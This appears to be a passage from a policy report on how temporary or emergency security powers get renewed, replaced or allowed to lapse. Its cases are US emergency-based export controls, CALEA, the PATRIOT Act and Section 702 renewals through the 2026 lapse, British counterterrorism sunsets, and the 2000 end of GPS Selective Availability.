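As an outside check, the original National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that the House of Representatives could not force a man's deportation by its own vote, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. That reasoning also made concurrent resolutions under the emergencies act unusable, so in 1985 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

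A president who wants to keep an emergency can therefore usually do so. In 2019 Congress passed a resolution to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed it and the House failed to override the veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in 2023, but President Biden signed the resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

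The six-monthly duty had even less effect. Neither house voted on ending an emergency until 2019, more than forty years after the act became law. An emergency continues if the houses ignore the duty, so members who would rather avoid the subject can do so by not acting.

About forty emergencies were in force at the beginning of 2024, and most of them supported economic sanctions. The oldest was Carter's emergency over Iran, then in its forty-fifth year. Many others have continued for close to a decade. Trump declared several more in 2025, so the number has probably risen.

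Most declared emergencies use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared an emergency regulate a wide range of economic transactions. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024) notes that changes in how presidents use these powers have led some people to question the law's oversight provisions. One such use kept a whole regulatory system running after its own statute had expired.

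### Export controls without an export statute

Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department required licences to export "dual-use" goods such as machine tools and powerful computers, which have both civilian and military uses. The act and its predecessors had expiry dates, which for a long time caused little trouble. Congress renewed the 1949 version seven times by 1965, mostly without changing it.

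By the end of the Cold War, members of Congress no longer agreed on what the controls were for. Some wanted to loosen them to help American exporters, while others thought earlier loosening had helped hostile countries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes how short extensions and emergency orders kept the system going from 1989 until the act expired in August 1994. On August 19, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12924, which declared an emergency under IEEPA and continued the regulations.

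Congress revived the act on November 13, 2000, but only until August 20, 2001. President George W. Bush ended Clinton's emergency in April 2001, then had to declare a new one in Executive Order 13222, which he signed on August 17. The order took effect at midnight between August 20 and 21 (Federal Register, 2001), so there was no gap in the controls. In this report's terms, each expiry was a replacement, because the statute ended but exporters still needed the same licences from the same department.

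The most basic of this arrangement's several legal weaknesses was the question of whether it involved an emergency at all. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, and Congress's failure to renew a law is neither foreign nor very unusual. The export control act had already lapsed in 1983 and 1984, and the lawyers Harris and Bialos took up the question then in *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls*. The government answered that the threat came from foreigners, who would have unrestricted access to American technology if the controls ended. This is a reasonable argument for export controls, but it is less convincing as a description of an emergency that lasts seventeen years, since Congress could have removed the problem at any time by passing a law.

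There were practical weaknesses too:

- The maximum penalties under IEEPA were lower than those under the expired act.
- Export-control agents lost their statutory power to make arrests, carry out search warrants and carry firearms. They had to become special deputy US marshals to do these things.
- IEEPA had no specific rule to keep companies' licence applications confidential.
- It also did not mention the rules against taking part in foreign boycotts. Some companies argued that the Commerce Department could no longer enforce them, although by early 1999 none had succeeded.

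In 2007 the department was still asking Congress to fix the enforcement problems, according to its fact sheet *The Export Enforcement Act of 2007*. Later that year Congress instead raised the penalties in IEEPA. This removed one of the main drawbacks of relying on the emergency, and so removed one of the reasons to end it.

### Why a permanent law took until 2018

Congress came close to passing a new export law several times. The House passed one in 1996, but the Senate only held a hearing on it. In 1999 a Senate committee approved another by 20 votes to 0, but several senators worried about national security kept it from a vote of the full Senate. The full Senate passed a bill by 85 to 14 on September 6, 2001. House committees heavily amended a separate House version, the Bush administration opposed their changes, and neither bill became law.

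The emergency probably made these failures easier to accept. If the controls had ended when the act expired, both sides would have had a strong reason to compromise quickly. Because emergency authority kept them in force, a senator could block a bill without becoming responsible for uncontrolled exports of military technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* listed continued reliance on emergency authority as one of Congress's options. But the disagreements were real, and Congress might have failed to pass a full rewrite anyway. It could then have passed another short extension, as it had before.

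Presidents renewed Bush's emergency every August. Trump (2018) gave the reason in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, issued on August 8: "the Congress has not renewed the Export Administration Act". Five days later he signed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the controls a permanent legal basis. Congress had attached it to the defence bill it passes every year, alongside tighter rules on foreign investment. Concern about China's access to American technology had given supporters of stricter controls a new argument, and using the defence bill meant they did not need a separate vote on export policy.

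The new law changed the legal basis for the controls more than the controls themselves. Under the U.S. Code's *Transition provisions*, the rules, orders and licences in force on August 13, 2018 stayed in force. The law fixed the emergency system's main weaknesses and removed the expiry date, so Congress no longer has to vote every few years to keep the controls. The government used this law for its June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models.

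Even then, Bush's emergency did not end. Congress had kept three sections of the 1979 act on certain sanctions, and the president still needed IEEPA to carry them out. Trump therefore renewed the emergency for another year in August 2019, as the International Trade Compliance Update reported. The notice still described the threat as related to the expiration of the 1979 act, although Congress had replaced the act a year earlier.

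## Surveillance and counterterrorism laws with and without an expiry date

American surveillance laws are a better test than declared emergencies of what happens when a legislature has to vote, because a president can renew an emergency with a short notice. Congress set no end date for its 1994 wiretap law, which is still in force. But it set expiry dates for parts of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and for section 702, a 2008 law on spying on foreigners through American companies. Some of the PATRIOT Act powers lapsed in 2020 and section 702 lapsed in June 2026, though much of the surveillance continued afterwards.

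### CALEA, a wiretap law with no end date

In the early 1990s phone companies were replacing their old switches with digital ones, and the FBI feared it would no longer be able to carry out court-approved wiretaps. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which President Clinton signed in October 1994. Phone companies already had to help with lawful wiretaps when they were able to, and CALEA required them to build their networks so that they always would be. A carrier had to be able to isolate one customer's calls and the numbers dialled, and send both to the police without the customer noticing.

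Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment that carriers had installed by the beginning of 1995. Carriers generally had to pay to adapt newer equipment themselves. A court could fine a company up to $10,000 a day for not complying. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, moved the main deadline from 1998 to 2000 because the industry and the FBI were still arguing about technical standards.

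CALEA and key escrow arose in the same years from the same police fears, but only CALEA took hold. Escrow depended on software companies and their customers choosing a product that few of them wanted. CALEA applied to a limited number of regulated phone companies, which had helped with wiretaps for decades, and it required nothing of their customers. Congress also avoided the most contentious issues by exempting "information services" such as email and not restricting encryption by customers. Once the law was in force, it continued to favour the police unless Congress changed it.

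The law's scope then grew without a vote in Congress. CALEA let the FCC cover a new service that had replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005, at the request of the Justice Department and the FBI, the commission used this clause to cover broadband providers and internet-calling services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The companies had until May 2007 to comply, at their own expense. Universities and civil-liberties groups sued, arguing that Congress had exempted the internet, but a federal appeals court upheld the extension by two votes to one. The FBI later wanted similar duties for messaging apps, but Congress never passed them, so the apps remain exempt under a law that has no expiry date.

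In late 2024, American officials confirmed that hackers working for China, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecom networks. According to the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, the hackers stole customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service that knows whom the police are watching can warn its own agents.

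Critics of escrow had long warned that other people would try to use access built for the police, and Salt Typhoon is good evidence that they were right. It does not quite prove that CALEA caused the damage, because the hackers also used ordinary flaws in network equipment, and phone companies would hold records of wiretap orders even without the law. Still, federal officials ended up advising people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which phone companies cannot read.

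In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, and proposed that they certify every year that they had a security plan. In November 2025 a new majority on the commission withdrew both by two votes to one. It considered the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to improvements that carriers had agreed to make voluntarily. Neither decision changed the carriers' duty to build in wiretap access. The breach led regulators to reconsider how well carriers guard that access, but because CALEA has no expiry date, Congress did not have to review the duty itself.

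### The PATRIOT Act powers that were to expire in 2005

President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It widened the surveillance powers of the FBI and the intelligence agencies, and Congress set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act were first due to expire at the end of 2005. That December, senators from both parties blocked the renewal bill, just as the New York Times revealed that the NSA had been eavesdropping on Americans' international calls without warrants. Congress passed two short extensions, then made fourteen of the provisions permanent in March 2006. Critics won some safeguards, including a clearer right for businesses to challenge an order for their records.

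The other two provisions kept an expiry date, and so did a related power from 2004:

- Section 215 let the FBI get a court order for business records and "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation.
- Roving wiretaps let agents follow a target who kept changing phones without getting a new order each time.
- The "lone wolf" provision allowed surveillance of a foreigner whom the government suspected of terrorism but could not link to any foreign group.

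Congress extended these powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011, without changing them. All that time, the government was secretly using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The public learned of it in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In May 2015, weeks before the next expiry date, a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The powers lapsed for about two days before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them but ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies.

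This is the clearest American case of an expiry date helping to shrink a surveillance power. A leak and a court ruling were also needed, and Congress had repeatedly renewed the power before either occurred.

After a short extension, the next expiry date was March 15, 2020. The House of Representatives passed a renewal four days earlier, but several senators wanted to amend it. The day after the powers expired, the Senate approved a 77-day extension, but the House had left Washington as the pandemic spread and never took it up. In May the Senate passed an amended renewal by 80 votes to 16. President Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, then threatened a veto. The Justice Department objected to the Senate's amendments, while some progressive Democrats thought the bill did too little to protect people's browsing histories. House leaders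 no longer had enough support to pass the bill and cancelled the planned vote, and the two chambers never agreed on a text.

The lapse had a limited effect in practice. Agents could keep using the old powers in investigations that had begun before the expiry date, and for offences committed before it. The NSA had already shut down what remained of its phone-records programme in 2019, and the government had never used the lone-wolf provision. New investigations did lose some access to records, because section 215 reverted to an older version that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms. But the FBI could still get many of the same records with grand-jury subpoenas. Congress probably found it easier to let these powers expire because the agencies no longer depended on them.

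### Section 702 and its renewals

The agencies depend much more on section 702. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) began as an emergency fix. Under FISA's original 1978 rules, the government needs an order from a special court for each person it watches, and must show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. After September 11 the Bush administration ran a programme outside these rules, and asked the court to approve it after the press exposed it. In 2007 the court insisted on judging each target itself. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which was to last 180 days. The act expired in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with a longer-lasting law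 that included section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces this history.

Under section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a yearly certification describing how the agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. If the court approves, the agencies can order American companies to hand over the communications of any foreigner abroad who fits the rules, without asking the court about each one. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collect the messages Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search the collected communications for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Most of the dispute over renewal has been about these searches.

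| Renewal | New expiry date | Main limits added | Main powers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None | None |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Rules for searching Americans' data; notice to Congress before collecting messages that only mention a target | None |
| December 2023 | April 19, 2024 | None | None |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 | Approval inside the FBI for searches about Americans; ban on collecting messages that only mention a target; more audits and public counts | More kinds of company; drug trafficking; vetting of foreign travellers |
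| April 2026 (first) | April 30, 2026 | None | None |
| April 2026 (second) | June 12, 2026 | None | None |

The 2024 renewal was by far the most thorough. *The surveillance law Congress can't quit*, a 2026 CyberScoop article, counts 56 changes. Except in emergencies, FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before they search for information about an American. They must also write down the facts that justify the search. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches about politicians and journalists. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of ordinary crimes, with some exceptions. The House rejected the change reformers wanted most, a warrant requirement, in a 212-212 tie.

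The same renewal widened the law. Agencies could now demand help from almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

Searches about Americans have fallen. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives official counts of 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. It is unclear how much the 2024 renewal contributed, because the count had already dropped to about 57,000 in 2023 and the new law partly wrote into law approval rules that the FBI had adopted on its own. The FBI may have adopted those rules because it knew a renewal vote was coming, in which case the expiry date still contributed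 to the decline. Goitein warned that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number could be much higher.

### What happened when the term ran out in 2026

Two days before Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, Trump signed an extension to April 30, and Congress then passed another, to June 12. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, held up the second extension to win a concession over a secret court opinion. In that opinion, issued in March, the court renewed the certification but found what Wyden called "major compliance problems". According to CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026), Wyden relented after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to ask for the opinion's release within 15 days. The opinion was still unpublished in early December.

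A longer renewal failed for reasons that had little to do with surveillance. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher penalties for abuse, but House leaders had won votes by adding a ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate refused to take up the bill on June 5, by 52 votes to 47. By then Trump had also chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to support any extension until Trump withdrew Pulte.

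On June 11 the House rejected a last short extension by 218 to 198. Only seven Democrats voted for it, whereas 147 had voted for the 2024 renewal, according to a fact sheet from Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee (Himes 2026). The fact sheet lists the renewal's reforms with approval. Nineteen Republicans also voted against the extension, some because it lacked a warrant requirement. Himes compared giving Pulte the power to search for Americans to putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old", as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. The dispute over Pulte was therefore partly about the law, because people's trust in a surveillance power depends on who holds it.

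The next day Congress missed the deadline, for the first time in nearly two decades according to *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (Shutt, 2026). (In 2024 it had been late by less than a day.) The statute's repeal took effect automatically, but the surveillance continued under a transition rule Congress had included. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order or directive in force on the expiry date stays in force until its own term ends. The court had approved the certification on March 17, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

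Some members of Congress doubted that companies would keep cooperating, because nobody had tested the transition rule in court. The legal risk to the government looks small, because the rule also preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits, and the court enforced similar wording in 2008 after the Protect America Act expired. A company that refuses could be fined $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

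The transition rule also removed most of the pressure to reach a deal. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers were in no hurry, although their leaders had issued dire warnings in June. Trump had said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

Supporters were still trying to restore the law in early December, perhaps by attaching it to the yearly defence bill. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (Banner and Backbone, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, one of them, thought it could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. More than 25 civil-society groups objected that attaching it to another bill would prevent a separate vote on warrants. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden had never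 felt so close to real reform. Himes wanted to act quickly because he expected a "very different 702" if the decision waited until 2027.

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally have to go back to individual court orders, though an executive order might avoid this. In June two Senate committee chairmen asked the administration to draft one, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. It would be a replacement much like the one that kept export controls in force after 1994.

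### How carefully British MPs renewed their powers

Renewals of temporary counterterrorism powers have attracted less attention in Britain than in the United States. British ministers usually renew these powers through an order that both houses of Parliament must debate and approve. Parliament can only accept or reject the order, and often has no more than 90 minutes to debate it. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes these debates.

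In 2003 the House of Lords debated whether to keep a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Four Lords spoke, including the minister proposing the renewal. In 2006, 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which could confine a suspect to his home for much of the day. In 2016 a Commons committee took 32 minutes to approve another five years of the milder restrictions that had replaced control orders. One of its members, Richard Arkless, complained that he had expected to hear how well the restrictions had worked but heard nothing about it.

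The debates evidently did little to correct the laws. Detention without trial ended because Britain's highest court ruled against it in December 2004, and control orders then replaced it. Low attendance at the debates does not prove that a decision was wrong, because members may have studied the subject elsewhere or agreed with the government.

One British power that did lapse allowed the police, from 2006, to hold a terrorism suspect for up to 28 days without charge. It had to be renewed every year. In a 2009 debate, Baroness Neville-Jones, then an opposition spokeswoman, said she had too little information to support a change. She became security minister after the 2010 election, and in January 2011 the new government let the limit fall back to 14 days simply by not proposing a renewal.

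### Do expiry dates restrain these laws or help them pass?

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates help to entrench the mistakes they are meant to correct. Legislators who dislike a harsh bill vote for it because it is temporary, then renew it without serious reconsideration when the date arrives. Berman attributes the weak renewals to supporters of expiry dates making wrong assumptions about how the world will have changed by then and underestimating how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy.

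Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues instead that an expiry date forces a president who wants to keep a power to explain what it is for and accept new limits. Presidents can veto a repeal, so ending a permanent power usually takes two-thirds of both houses, whereas half of the House or, under the Senate's rules, about forty senators can block a renewal. Lauenroth's example of a law without an expiry date is the 2001 authorisation of force against those responsible for September 11. Presidents have cited it nearly forty times, for operations in countries as far apart as Niger and Yemen.

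Berman's account fits the early American renewals well. In 2006 Congress made most of the temporary PATRIOT Act powers permanent, and in 2012 it renewed section 702 unchanged. The secret phone-records programme also counts against Lauenroth's claim that expiry dates make the executive more open, because it continued through four extensions of section 215 without the public knowing.

It is harder to test whether expiry dates help harsh laws pass. The best evidence comes from Australia. According to *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016), the government had to accept a three-year limit in 2003 before the opposition would agree to let the domestic intelligence agency question and detain people who were not suspects. Parliament then renewed the powers for ten years, although a parliamentary committee had recommended five. In 2014 it extended them again,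 even though the agency had never used the detention power and an official reviewer had found that nobody could describe a situation in which detention was necessary. Parliament abolished the detention power in 2020 but widened the questioning power.

The PATRIOT Act is weaker evidence. It passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, so it would probably have passed without any expiry dates. Lauenroth replies that this kind of criticism mistakes a correlation for a cause. That seems right for the PATRIOT Act but not for the Australian law, because the opposition made the expiry date a condition of its support.

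Later events support Lauenroth more. The reforms of 2015 and 2024 both came at renewals, and reformers would have had much less leverage over permanent laws. Congress has not reopened the central requirement of CALEA, a permanent law, in more than thirty years, even after Salt Typhoon. But renewals also gave the agencies a chance to ask for broader powers, which Congress granted in 2024.

Neither theory predicted the causes of the American lapses. Berman expected presidents to get their renewals, but Trump helped sink the 2020 bill with a veto threat and the 2026 extension with an unpopular appointment. Lauenroth expected Congress to weigh the merits of the power, but in 2026 members were also fighting over a digital currency and the president's choice of intelligence chief. Lauenroth acknowledges that a dysfunctional Congress might let a power lapse, and considers this an ordinary risk of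 democracy.

The expiry dates allowed a minority, or a distracted majority, to end these powers, but they seldom made legislators want to. In most of these cases the push came from something else, such as a leak, a court ruling, an election or a collapse of trust in the people who would use the power. Congress has not yet faced the full pressure of an expiry date over Section 702, because the surveillance has never stopped. It will face that pressure on March 17, 2027, unless it renews the law first.

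## The deliberate blurring of civilian GPS, ended in 2000

For most of the 1990s, the Defense Department deliberately made the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate than the military one, a practice called Selective Availability. The department eventually recommended ending it, unlike the agencies that used the surveillance powers, which nearly always wanted to keep them. President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, almost six years before the target date he had set, and no president has brought it back.

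### How the military blurred the signal

A GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver uses the delay in each signal to work out its distance from several satellites, then uses those distances to calculate where it is. Radio waves travel 30 metres in 100 billionths of a second, so a tiny error in a satellite's clock can make the calculated position fall on the wrong street.

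The designers expected the encrypted military signal to be accurate to about 10 metres and the open civilian signal to about 100. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap between the two, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500, changed the figure to 100 in 1983, and began blurring the civilian signal on March 25, 1990.

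The blurring added two kinds of error. "Dither" varied the time on the satellites' clocks, and "epsilon" falsified the orbital positions that the satellites broadcast. Both followed a secret code, so military receivers with the right keys could remove them. Without the keys, a surveyor standing still could reduce some of the error by averaging readings over time, but a moving car or missile could not. Access to the accurate signal was restricted, much like access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

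The Pentagon mainly feared that an enemy would use GPS to aim weapons at American forces. It believed that an unauthorised user would need a lot of effort to get accuracy better than 100 metres.

### Why it gave so little protection

The blurring was meant to give American forces an advantage in wartime, but after about six months the military had to turn it off for the Gulf War, its largest war of the decade. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, American forces had too few military receivers. The Defense Department bought more than 10,000 civilian ones, according to the National Academies. Many soldiers also used sets they had brought with them or received from their families, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996). Blurring would have given these troops inaccurate positions, so the government set the error to zero in September 1990 and restored it in July 1991. It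 also removed the error during the first operations in Haiti.

Meanwhile, civilians learned to remove the error with a technique called differential GPS. A reference station sits at a precisely surveyed position, so its true distance to each satellite is known. The station compares this with the distance implied by the satellite's signal and broadcasts the difference. A nearby receiver picks up almost the same error and can subtract it. A false clock reading affects every receiver equally, but the effect of a false orbit varies by location, so services covering wide areas also had to send orbit corrections for each satellite.

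Dither made the corrections more demanding. Without it, a satellite's clock would take about 22 minutes to drift far enough to cause an error of 20 centimetres. With it, stations had to send new corrections fast enough to keep up with the deliberate changes. But this was mostly a matter of radio capacity, and the corrections removed natural errors along with the deliberate ones. A civilian who used a good service could therefore get a more accurate position than a soldier with a military receiver, as the council's figures for the mid-1990s show:

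| Signal | 95 percent of positions fall within |
|---|---|
| Civilian, blurred | 100 metres |
| Civilian, not blurred | About 30 metres |
| Military | 21 metres |
| Civilian, with the best correction services | Close to 1 metre |

By 1995 commercial services that corrected the deliberate error in civilian GPS covered most of the world's populated areas. The Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers were planning correction systems that would together cover the whole United States, so the government was about to spend money removing an error it was adding itself. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, also broadcast an open signal about as accurate as unblurred GPS.

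Pentagon officials replied that enemies would probably use the plain civilian signal because it took less skill, and that American forces could destroy or jam correction stations in a war. The National Research Council was not convinced. Anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could also set up a correction station, which took less than an hour and was hard to detect. Accuracy of 100 metres was also enough for a chemical or biological attack on a city. The council concluded that the military should jam the signal near the fighting whether or not it blurred the signal everywhere else.

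The think tank RAND reached a similar view of the threat in a study for the White House. It calculated that basic GPS guidance could make a Scud-type missile 20 to 25 percent more accurate, and that unblurring the signal would hardly change that gain because so many other things affect a missile's aim. The council wanted the error set to zero immediately and the feature deactivated after three years, but RAND thought officials should decide only after the military had developed other countermeasures.

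### The 1996 promise to end it

The blurring also made commercial GPS products less useful. A car's navigation system could be off by a block or two and could not distinguish between parallel highways. Ambulance dispatchers could not pinpoint an accident. By 2000 there were more than four million GPS receivers in use, and officials expected that year's market to reach $8 billion, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*.

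Foreign governments had a further reason to object, since the Pentagon could change the error at any time. The Los Angeles Times article *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* reported RAND's warning that users from Japan to Europe were considering competing systems. A study for Congress, which the aviation reporter Ramon Lopez quoted, called it understandable that some governments would not fully commit to GPS while the Pentagon had this control.

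Congress acted first. *Public Law 104-106* (1996), passed that February, barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after May 1 unless it sent two committees a plan, with dates, for denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians and for making American receivers harder to jam. The blurring would therefore end by default, but the Pentagon could prevent this by submitting the plan. It presumably did, because the blurring continued for four more years.

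Clinton issued his own directive on March 28. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) said the government intended to end Selective Availability "within a decade", while giving the military enough time and money to prepare. From 2000 the president would decide every year whether to continue it, on the advice of the defence secretary. The defence secretary had to consult the transportation secretary and the director of central intelligence. In the meantime, the Pentagon was to develop other ways of preventing hostile use of GPS.

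The directive was weaker than a sunset clause because an intention does not bind anyone. If a president had skipped the yearly decision, the blurring would have continued. But the directive did specify who had to decide and the year the decisions would start. It also required the Pentagon to build the substitute first, which was close to what RAND had advised. Congress made that last duty law in 1997, and the U.S. Code's *Global Positioning System* still requires the Pentagon to develop measures that make continuous use of Selective Availability unnecessary.

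### The switch-off in May 2000

Clinton ended the blurring at the first of the yearly decisions. Declassified papers from the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) include the advice he received. Defense Secretary William Cohen had concluded that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility" and that the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed it. Staff of the National Security Council and the White House science office added that enemy weapons using GPS had not appeared as expected, and that the military had shown it could block the signal in one region. They admitted that the decision was "not risk-free", but every agency involved supported it.

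The president's advisers also hoped that a quick decision would discourage Europe from building its own satellite system, Galileo. They did not mention correction services in the final memo. An early draft had noted that there were many ways to get very precise positions despite the blurring, but someone crossed this out, perhaps only to shorten the text. The government has kept most of Cohen's own recommendation secret, so it is hard to tell how much the correction services influenced him. The services seem the most likely reason he saw little military value in the restriction, given how much the Pentagon had heard about them since 1995.

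The error disappeared worldwide within a minute or two, shortly after midnight in Washington on May 2, and nobody needed a new receiver. According to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, 95 percent of positions at a reference station in Kentucky fell within 45.0 metres on May 1 and within 6.3 metres on May 3. The station's receiver could correct for atmospheric errors that ordinary sets could not, so most people's results were probably somewhat worse. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* records that officials had predicted only that civilian accuracy would improve from 100 metres to 20.

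Officials told the public that the United States did not intend to use Selective Availability ever again. But Clinton ordered the Pentagon to do nothing that would prevent its reactivation. His advisers explained in their secret memo that removing the feature would be costly, and that it might be useful in the "unlikely event" of a sudden new threat. In an earlier draft, the condition was much easier to meet, requiring only a threat to national interests.

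The attacks of September 11, 2001 came sixteen months after the public promise. The government issued public statements reaffirming that civilian GPS would stay available and accurate, and did so again during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to its page on *Selective Availability*. The ratchet hypothesis would predict a return to the old restriction in such an emergency, and officials could have restored it just by changing a setting.

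The Air Force still planned to include the feature in its next generation of satellites, GPS III. In March 2007 a new advisory board met under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, and objected that the plan made other countries distrust GPS, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation* reported. On September 18 the government announced that it would buy the satellites without the feature. The Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites* describes this as making the decision of 2000 permanent, which is fair, although the new satellites would take years to replace the old ones. Any president could have reversed the 2000 decision overnight, but once the new satellites were the only ones in use, bringing the restriction back would require redesigning and replacing them.

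### Was regional jamming a replacement?

Officials presented regional denial as a substitute, writing in *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) that the military would develop it "in lieu of global degradation". Regional denial means jamming the civilian frequency around a battlefield while American forces navigate by an encrypted signal on another frequency. This is why Clinton's order kept the military signal encrypted. Jamming takes little power because GPS signals are weak when they reach the ground. RAND cited tests in which a one-watt jammer disrupted a commercial receiver 22 kilometres away.

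In 1995, jamming was not yet ready to replace blurring. Most military receivers had to pick up the civilian signal before they could lock on to the encrypted one, so jamming the civilian signal would also have disrupted American forces' receivers. The National Research Council thought manufacturers could already build receivers without this weakness, and the military could train its troops to work under jamming in less than three years.

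For almost all civilians, the restriction really did end in 2000. It had reduced GPS accuracy for every civilian on earth, all the time, and a driver in Ohio or Kenya no longer gets a position with deliberate error added. The military still has a separate signal with some advantages, but it doesn't degrade the public signal to preserve them.

People near a war may be worse off under jamming than they were under Selective Availability. An ambulance driver in a besieged city would then have had a position up to 100 metres out, which is still of some use, but jamming leaves the driver with no position at all. The law requires the Pentagon to be able to deny GPS "in a particular area" without hindering peaceful use elsewhere, but sets no limit on the size of the area or how long the jamming may last. Congress has also reduced its oversight. In 2003 it dropped a requirement that no longer had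 much purpose, which was to report the president's latest decision on Selective Availability, and in 2013 it abolished the regular reports on GPS.

Regional jamming is therefore a narrower and harsher substitute for the blurring, but the military had good reason to develop it even if the blurring had continued. A blurred signal could still guide a weapon into a city, and correction services could make it more accurate. Jamming made the end of the blurring easier to accept, because the Pentagon could give up a restriction that no longer worked without giving up the aim behind it.

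Europe built Galileo despite hopes that ending the blurring would prevent it, and since 2018 American law has generally required new military GPS receivers to be able to use Galileo's signals. It is impossible to know whether ending the blurring earlier would have changed Europe's mind. But the rival systems have made a return to blurring even less attractive, because an enemy could switch to another country's satellites while everyone who relied on GPS alone would get less accurate positions.

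## Controls on dangerous chemicals and pathogens

The United States stopped blurring GPS signals because the department in charge no longer saw much use in it. An American security programme for chemical plants had an expiry date and lapsed in July 2023, even though the agency in charge, the main industry groups and nearly all of the House of Representatives wanted to keep it. The American rules on dangerous pathogens had similar support but no expiry date, and they are still in force.

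### Which chemical plants the programme covered

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate security at chemical plants, because terrorists might release a plant's chemicals, steal them to make weapons or sabotage them. DHS issued its rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in 2007.

Any site that held more than a set amount of any of 322 listed chemicals had to report its holdings to the US Department of Homeland Security in an online survey. The rules therefore reached universities, hospitals and farm suppliers as well as chemical manufacturers. *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (Gottron, 2020) reports that about 42,000 sites had answered by December 2019 and that the department judged 3,310 of them high-risk. The department sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers, with about 5 percent in the highest.

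Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, deliveries, computer security and staff checks. Sites in higher tiers had to do more. Officials could reject a plan that fell short, but the law did not let them require any particular measure. Inspectors came every two years, and the department could fine a site or eventually shut it down.

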